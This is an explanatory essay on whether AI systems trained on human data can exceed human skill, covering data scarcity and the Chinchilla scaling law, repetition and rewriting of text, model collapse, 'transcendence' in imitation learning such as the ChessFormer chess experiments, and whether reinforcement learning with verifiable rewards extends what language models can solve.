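Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later. That 2.4-fold growth was exactly on trend. The same trend would have produced a dataset of about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026, but no dataset reported in 2026 is close to that size. This fits Forethought's view that good internet text had become scarce by 2025, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers found better uses for their money, such as reinforcement learning. The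 leading American laboratories mostly keep their token counts secret, so their trend could be different.

Computing power gives a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use the full stock of text at 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many. If all of Grok 4's computation had gone into pre-training at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

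The published totals also overstate how much human text these models were trained on, because other models generated some of the training text. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, and Arcee drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. Solar Open's developers, who lacked enough good Korean text, generated 4.5 trillion tokens, and generated text made up as much as 64% of the mix in the later phases of training.

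### What the scaling law implies

A shortage matters only if models lose much by it. Researchers estimate the loss with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The standard one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its nickname from their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction loss, the same −log p per token that pre-training lowers. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants the researchers fit to the results. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret the three terms as follows.

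- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, since a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways.
- A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small. A small network can't represent all the patterns in the text, however much it reads.
- B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. It shrinks as D grows.

With the original Chinchilla constants, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the data term is about 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Going from Llama 3's dataset to the whole estimated stock, which is twenty times as much text, would therefore lower the loss by 0.048. On a geometric average, the model would assign about 5% more probability to the correct next token. An infinite supply of text after that would raise this probability by less than another 4%. Later refits change the constants, so the exact figures are unreliable,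 but the data term keeps the same general shape.

Returns from additional text diminish smoothly. Each doubling of the text removes about 18% of the remaining data term, and halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. If the text stops growing while models keep getting bigger, the loss falls toward a plateau at E plus the data term. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still deliver gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before the plateau.

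The second lesson is that nothing in the formula corresponds to human ability. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and E depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on how skilled its authors were. Predicting a text perfectly can require more knowledge than its author had. To predict the measurements in a physics paper, for instance, a model would have to know the results before reading them, while the physicist learned them only by running the experiment.

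The formula is also a poor guide to how much ability a given fall in loss adds. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 60%. The average loss falls by only 0.004, but the model has gone from nearly always failing at the calculation to usually succeeding. A fall of 0.048 spread over commas and common phrases would matter much less. So more text could add a lot of ability even if the data term is small, and we can't tell from a plateau in the loss which abilities have stopped improving.

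### Stone's bound

James Stone, of the University of Sheffield, tries to show that diminishing returns are inevitable. Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, a preprint, starts from the premise that the information in the training set limits any system's performance. He derives a bound on how much one more item can add to a set of n items:

ΔH = 0.5 × log₂((n + 1)/n) bits

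The second item can add at most half a bit, the third at most 0.29 of a bit, and the 101st at most 0.007.

The bound for each item shrinks quickly, but the total has no maximum. The bounds for all the items between n and 2n add up to exactly half a bit, whatever n is, so each doubling of the training set can add as much as the one before. "Information" here can't mean the number of facts, since a second textbook contains more than half a bit of new facts. The same expression arises in estimating a single quantity from repeated noisy measurements, where doubling the number of measurements narrows the error by a factor of √2, or half a bit.

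Stone's result supports the claim that each extra item helps less than the last, but it does not place a limit at human level. It also applies to a fixed kind of training set, so it is no evidence that a system couldn't gain more from a different source.

### Getting more out of a fixed stock

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold a year. Developers will therefore have plenty of computing power to spend on each token, and researchers have looked for ways to use it to train better models.

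The simplest is to repeat the text. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for what repetition is worth, which Ni and colleagues reproduce:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of extra passes after the first, R* is a fitted constant, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would work equally well. However many times the text is repeated, the extra passes help no more than R* times U of fresh text would. If R* is 14, near the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered, four passes are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and forty passes to one pass over about 14 times as much.

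Kim and colleagues found that repeating data can make a model worse, which this formula assumes never happens. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes made the models overfit, meaning they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Increasing model size helped only up to a point, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million.

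The researchers changed the ordinary training method in two ways. They raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, to about thirty times its usual value. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined, even with unlimited computing power. Running many models takes a lot of computing power, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

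Their fits predict that the gain will persist with more text, but 200 million tokens is over a million times less than the estimated stock, so this is a long extrapolation. Even if the prediction holds, a fivefold saving would delay the shortage by less than two years at the old growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

Diffusion language models learn by filling in tokens hidden at random, rather than by predicting the next token, so each pass over a text can train them on different gaps. Ni and colleagues found that these models need two to five times as much data as next-token models when each text is used only once, but that they can be trained on the same text far more times before performance suffers. Their formula predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. The later passes may help very little, so this doesn't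 make the text 1,100 times as valuable.

Much of the apparent advantage of diffusion came from a weak comparison. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on 100 million distinct tokens. At 257 million parameters, with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the ordinary model may not be ahead. Xu and colleagues then applied the hiding trick to ordinary models, training them on both intact and partly hidden text. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

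They also found a flaw in applying the Chinchilla formula to repeated text. The formula adds a model-size term to a data term, so it predicts that a data shortage raises the loss of large and small models by the same amount. In their experiments, the increase was greater for large models. The calculation with 15 trillion and 300 trillion tokens therefore applies best when a model is trained on each piece of text only once.

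Another approach is to rewrite the text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used small language models to rephrase human documents or convert them to other formats. For example, a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, became a question and answer. They trained the rewriting models to write clearly, stay faithful to the source and focus on material the main model had not yet learned. The main models had 400 million to 2 billion parameters and access to a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

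Rewriting made the human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simple repetition did. The two larger models even did better than models trained on the same amount of fresh human text, which is surprising if rewriting adds no information. This may be partly because the rewriting models had already learned from a lot of other text. Yu and Xiong reward faithfulness to keep that knowledge out, but they acknowledge that the comparison with fresh text isn't like for like.

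Developers already rewrite text on a large scale. For example, DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for Trinity Large. But rewriting, like repetition and weight decay, only helps with a shortage in the amount of text. It can't teach a model how to run the machines in a particular factory if no document explains how.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also badly degrade a model. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first. They called the result model collapse.

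Suppose, for example, that one human document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Each generation loses more rare facts this way, while common ones survive, so the output becomes more and more uniform.

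The usual reply is that developers can keep the human text. If the original 10,000 documents stay in every training set, each generation of models is trained on the rare fact at least once. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in which mixing human and generated text reduced the problem, but they say only that it helps "to some extent". Yu and Xiong kept the human documents in the training mix, tied each rewritten version to its source, and found no collapse.

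Model collapse is therefore a risk of careless training more than a limit on AI. Avoiding it takes effort, though, because developers can't always tell which web pages a model wrote. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data for this reason. Generated text is safest when something outside the model keeps it accurate, such as a human source document or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check.

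## Why learning from people need not stop at human skill

The third premise of the ceiling argument is that human data contains at most human ability. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* sets out to refute a version in which a model can get only about as smart as the smartest person who wrote any of its training text. One reason to doubt the premise is that people write down much that they could not have worked out by thinking. Another is that a model learns from many people at once.

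### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Predicting a writer's next word can take more intelligence than the writer needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) with a list of products of two primes. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two primes and write "829,348,951 = 7,919 × 104,729", but a model that predicts this line from left to right is given the product first and has to find the factors. The obvious method, dividing by each prime in turn, takes a thousand attempts, because 7,919 is the thousandth prime. If the primes had several hundred digits each, multiplying them would still be quick, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them from their product in a reasonable time.

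His other, less artificial examples are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about a particular day's events. One commenter on Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* adds stock prices, and another mentions the output of chess engines. People have posted many games between programs like Stockfish, and a model that predicted those games perfectly would have to play as well as Stockfish does.

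*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives a historical example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never discovered the laws that govern the planets. If a model were trained only on texts written up to 1601, including his journal, it would have to predict each entry. Any change to the network that helped it predict when Mars would appear to reverse direction would lower its loss, so training would favour an understanding of planetary motion that Brahe never had.

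Yudkowsky also points out that predicting a mistake is different from making one. An actor who knows you well enough to reproduce your errors on stage needn't be prone to them. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a small, fixed amount of computation for each.

### What training rewards and what a network learns

The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, but this doesn't show that any actual network will improve. Suppose a model has learned only the format of the line about primes, and assigns equal probability to all ten possibilities for each digit of the factors. Its loss is about 2.3 per digit, and learning to factor would remove nearly all of that. But if the factors are too large to find in the number of steps the network performs per token, the loss will stay at 2.3 however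 long the training lasts. Such lines are also very rare, so a network of limited size will reduce its average loss more by improving at common kinds of text.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised this objection. One saw no reason to think that existing architectures, at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of data, could become such good predictors. Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that he was answering a narrower claim, that training on human text can't make a system any smarter than the text. I think his argument shows that human text doesn't impose this limit, but not how far a given model will get.

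Some evidence supports the practical doubt. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that current methods may fall short, and mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Those studies come close to testing the Brahe example experimentally.

Even if a model had found a better theory than human experts have, it might not use that theory when asked a question. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares two ways of asking a model about Venus. After "Where will Venus be on June 16?", the most likely text is a human astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's errors. After "On June 16 Venus was observed to be", the most likely text is an observation. Such a model would therefore give the astronomers' answer to the first prompt and the true position to the second.

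Another objection, which a commenter under Yudkowsky's post credits to Yann LeCun, is that errors compound. A model learns to continue human text, but when it writes a long answer, it continues its own. If it writes that a queen was captured in a chess game when it wasn't, it goes on as if that were true and drifts further from anything in its training data. With a 0.1% chance of an error at each token, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct. But this calculation assumes that the model can never recover from an error, and people often recover from theirs by rereading and correcting what they wrote.

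### How a copy can beat its sources

A model might also surpass its teachers on ordinary questions, with no records of planets or chess engines to learn from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this possibility using a set-up with four parts.

- There are k experts. For an input x, such as a chess position, fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives the answer y.
- A reward r(x, y) measures how good each answer is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs.
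- For each training input, one of the experts, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the answer.
- The model f̂ predicts these answers as well as possible, with unlimited data.

Transcendence means that the model earns more than the best expert:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Their first result, Proposition 1, is that this never happens if the model's answers are drawn with the probabilities it learned. The best possible predictor gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its reward is therefore the average of theirs:

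R(f̂) = (1/k) × (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three experts score 40, 50 and 60, a perfect imitator of all three scores 50 on average. Under these assumptions, the ceiling can be proved, and it is lower than most people who believe in a ceiling assume.

The way round it is to change how the program that runs the model picks answers. It normally draws each one at random, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and as the temperature approaches zero the likeliest answer gets all the probability. (The proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

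Suppose that every chess position offers seven moves, of which one is best. Each expert picks the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. At temperature 1, a model trained to imitate these experts also picks the best move 40% of the time. That rises to 73% at temperature 0.5, about 98% at 0.25, and 100% at 0. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as holding a vote among the experts and playing the winning move.

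The vote can also go wrong. If the experts find the best move 40% of the time but make the same tempting mistake half the time, then at temperature zero the model always makes that mistake and does worse than any of its teachers. Similarly, always taking the most likely answer corrects an error that 30% of authors make, but guarantees one that 70% make. By Proposition 2, a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the winner of the vote does.

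Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote outperforms the experts in two simple cases. In Proposition 3, a single expert answers at random some fraction of the time and gives the best answer otherwise. A model trained on this expert's answers outperforms the expert. In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses in all others, and the test covers at least two fields. With ten such experts and seven possible answers, the right answer gets about 23% of the votes and each wrong one about 13%, so the vote is always right even though nine of the ten experts are guessing.

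### A chess model stronger than the players it learned from

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models, called ChessFormer, on human games from the website Lichess. Each had 50 million parameters. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and the third on players up to 1500. The training text consisted of moves in standard notation and the result of each game, so the models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strength settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

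At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of around 1500. By the standard formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model outperformed the players it learned from, as expected from Proposition 1. The low-temperature result is also some evidence against the worry about compounding errors, because ChessFormer had made half the moves in every game it had to continue.

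The model gained its 500 points mainly by blundering less than the players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and compared each move with 100 alternatives drawn at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Playing at low temperature raised that chance by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by much more in a small number of positions. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1, so it still missed the best move in most positions.

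The third model did not get past 1500, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who does the same. A vote cancels out beginners' blunders because they blunder in different ways, but it can't correct for a deep tactic that better players may all overlook.

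They support this by measuring how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than a hundred times. The choices varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. This is fairly weak evidence, because stronger players would agree more often even if they only agreed on good moves, and because most middle-game positions are unique, so they weren't measured. Alternatively, a small network that plays from a list of moves may get stuck near 1500 whatever it trains on, which would explain why the first two models ended up level. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

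A simpler simulation provides better evidence that diversity helps, because the researchers controlled the diversity directly. Five artificial experts each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort data into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large enough and the temperature was low.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

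### Specialists, and facts that no single expert knows

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but in practice who writes depends on the subject. Lawyers, for example, write much of the text about law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes skill denoising, the cancelling of errors, from skill selection and skill generalisation.

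Selection means answering each question as the people who know about it would. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that faithfully imitates their writing scores 78% in both fields, even at temperature 1. If each writes half the text in both fields, the model scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%.

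For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both in this way only if the following is positive on average over the test questions:

(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b)

For this to work, people who know more about a question must tend to write more about it. Cunningham points out that this isn't true for some subjects. The people who write most about astrology or conspiracy theories are often the least accurate, so a model that imitates the usual author on those subjects will do worse than the average person.

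Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, which no model could have read about. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

In the denoising test, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20%, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got over 80% right at temperature zero but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. As in chess, the true answer wins the vote because about twenty experts agree on it, while the other eighty scatter their answers over many false ones. The test shows what a vote can achieve under ideal conditions, because it made the experts' errors independent, whereas many people usually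 share a real misconception.

In the selection test, the experts had different specialities and each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

Generalisation is harder, because no expert knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows that the character Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can work out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the model what two-step questions look like, they added 80,000 two-step facts, both steps of which a single expert knew.

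The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that combined different experts' knowledge, it got 34% right, while simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, got 20%. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it first write down the intermediate answer, the name of the place, raised the score to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selection, since the model then only needs to recall one fact after another, each known to some expert.

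They also offer a theory of when a model will learn to combine facts, which assumes that training favours the simplest rule that fits. Memorising two-step facts takes one lookup-table entry for each, whereas combining single facts takes one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed number for the method of combining them. Combining is therefore simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed number. Their experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the theory predicts success unless the method takes more than about 25,500 entries. The model still got two thirds of the questions wrong when it answered without an intermediate step. Either the method takes more entries than that in this kind of network, or training favours simple rules less strongly than the theory assumes.

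### Beyond any one expert, or beyond all of them

A vote over chess moves can only elect a move that somebody played. In the example with seven moves, 40% of the experts' choices were already right, and the vote merely identified them. Selection has the same limit. At best, it matches an imaginary reader who always knows which expert to believe. Cunningham reserves the term "super-strong" for performance that beats the best human on each question taken separately, and argues that noise reduction and specialisation can't produce it on their own. (Averaging numerical estimates can, on occasion. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, the average beats both.)

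Combining knowledge can go further, and Cunningham gives a small mathematical model of how. As a shopping example, suppose Ann and Bob both know that a hat, a scarf and a pair of gloves cost $100 together. Ann also knows that buying a hat and gloves while returning a scarf costs $60, so the scarf must cost $20. Bob also knows that buying a hat and scarf while returning gloves costs $80, so the gloves must cost $10. Neither can work out the cost of buying a hat while returning both other items. An AI model trained on all their receipts can work out that the hat costs $70, so buying it and returning the other two costs $70 − $20 − $10 = $40.

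Ann and Bob could have found this out by comparing notes, so the answer lies within what they know together. That limit is much looser than it sounds, because nobody can compare notes with every author on the internet, and every theorem that anyone will ever prove from today's axioms already follows from things people know. The constraint on a model here is its ability to draw those conclusions, and the two-step test suggests that imitation alone gives it only a modest amount of that ability.

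A model could exceed what people jointly know only by finding something in their records that none of them had noticed, as in the Brahe example. Simple statistical methods can do this. Cunningham cites research since the 1950s in which linear regression predicted outcomes better than clinical experts did from the same few cues. But in 2023 he knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people by finding a pattern they had missed.

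One difficulty is that many tests cannot detect when a model outperforms the people it learned from. If people's labels for a set of photographs are treated as correct, a model that spots a dog they all missed is marked wrong. Cunningham suggests blurring photographs whose contents are already known, and comparing how well people and models trained only on human labels identify what is in them.

People can also teach a skill they don't have, because they are often better at judging work than at producing it. Cunningham describes an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham doubts that the human writers were trying to meet the same criteria. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* points out that this method can improve a model only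 as far as raters can tell better work from worse. If they can't follow either of two proofs, their preferences won't help the model find the correct one.

Abreu and colleagues leave one further possibility, which they call skill discovery, outside their framework. Reed pointed out that some knowledge depends on studies nobody has run yet, and imitation can't supply it. For example, pooling every pharmacologist's opinion won't establish how a new drug affects the liver if existing chemistry and biology don't settle the question.

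## What practice against an automatic check adds

People can sometimes discover things nobody knows yet by trial and error, and an AI system can run trials on a large scale if something other than a person scores them. A system that learns this way makes its own training data by repeating four steps.

1. Attempt. The system tries a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
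2. Check. A program scores each attempt.
3. Reinforce. Training shifts the system towards the choices behind the high-scoring attempts.
4. Repeat. The adjusted system makes new attempts, which are better on average, so the next round of data is better too.

None of these steps needs an example of good work. People still choose the tasks and build the check.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves and the rules. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the more general AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go.

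For each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the result. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better.

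*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, includes chess games that the program won against Stockfish. AlphaZero won them while evaluating 80,000 positions a second, about one 875th of Stockfish's 70 million.

So the second premise of the ceiling argument fails for board games, but they suit this kind of training unusually well. They take little compute to play, and they allow self-play, in which the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. Every decisive game therefore has a winner whose moves training can reinforce, whether the players are beginners or champions. The difficulty of a fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the learner in this way.

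### The same loop in mathematics and programming

For language models, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several solutions to a problem, typically 8 or 16. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a test suite, and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the formula behind one widely used version, GRPO. Each attempt's weight in training is

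(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A modest list of problems can yield a lot of data this way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The models generated 1.6 million attempts, or up to 27 billion tokens. Good problems, reliable checks and computing power are then the scarce resources.

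In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton generalise this idea, proposing that AI should learn from experience. AlphaZero is the best evidence for their proposal. How far the proposal extends depends on whether the same loop can take language models beyond what they learned from human text, and on how many tasks have a usable score.

### Pass@k, and the case that practice adds no new ability

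A model that improves from 10% to 25% on a test may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

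where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, a random batch of 64 has a 44% chance of including at least one of them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

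| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was almost three times as likely as the base model to succeed on its first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer of the problems within 256 attempts. On a 2024 competition exam, the trained model eventually solved 19 problems, all among the 23 the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to check for lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

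They concluded that RLVR makes existing reasoning more reliable but doesn't create new reasoning. They suggested that language allows so many possible answers that a model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, has to start from what pre-training made likely. Its attempts then seldom stray far from that. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

One exception is MATH500, an easier test, on which all six training algorithms they compared finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Pass@256 is also a generous standard, because one correct answer in 256 helps a user only if they know which it is. Someone who asks a question once, without an automatic check, gets pass@1 accuracy, which rose a lot with training.

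Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is what the base model can do in a few hundred attempts, and nothing requires that to match human skill.

### How rare a success can be

A model's success rate before practice explains much of the dispute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, this is about 92% for 256 attempts, so training will usually have a success to reinforce. At one in a million, even a thousand attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of earning any reward. Five attempts would usually fail on either problem, but practice will probably help only with the first.

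*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary RLVR. On the problems that most need new reasoning, the model produces no correct attempts to learn from.

Practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones that it would otherwise almost never get right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of getting a chain of reasoning right falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. Its success rate is then about one in a million on a 20-step problem but about 3% on a 5-step problem, so 256 attempts at the shorter problem will almost certainly include a success. If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the success rate on the 20-step problem rises to about 12%, even though the model has learned no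 new kind of step.

### Evidence that practice can extend what a model solves

Liu and colleagues' ProRL (2025), an early reply to Yue and colleagues, used prolonged training. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where it had started out weak, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen3-14B improved its pass@1 on a task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. More often, though, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics.

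Sun and colleagues got a more dramatic result with a skill that the model could hardly have learned from the web. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. They invented a programming notation for it and wrote new puzzles, such as accepting only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

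Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed, as expected from the arithmetic. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This also stalled after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct, but it had moved the model close enough to a solution for the original reward to work. After they switched back, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

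So reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure that it previously could not carry out in any realistic number of attempts. This required a check that measured partial progress, and the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but remained weak on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea.

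Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further practice on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it narrows the model's range of approaches and can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later practice was on problems it had nearly mastered. On two harder tests, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

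They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these but stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time. But when the model practised only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four tests. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was three extra problems on a 30-problem competition paper.

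Other experiments suggest that practice helps models recombine skills. In Countdown, a player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, such as using 8, 2 and 3 to make 7 with 8 ÷ 2 + 3. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every puzzle with this pattern from the training set, along with longer puzzles built on it. The base model could write expressions of this form but very rarely used them when needed. After practice on the remaining puzzles, it learned to use them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised accuracy on unseen combinations of known functions by about 40 percentage points on average.

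Practice may add more when a model uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must identify the director before it can search for the nationality. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence that practice adds more than imitation is stronger. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved 73 questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine that the imitation-trained model didn't, and missed one that it did.

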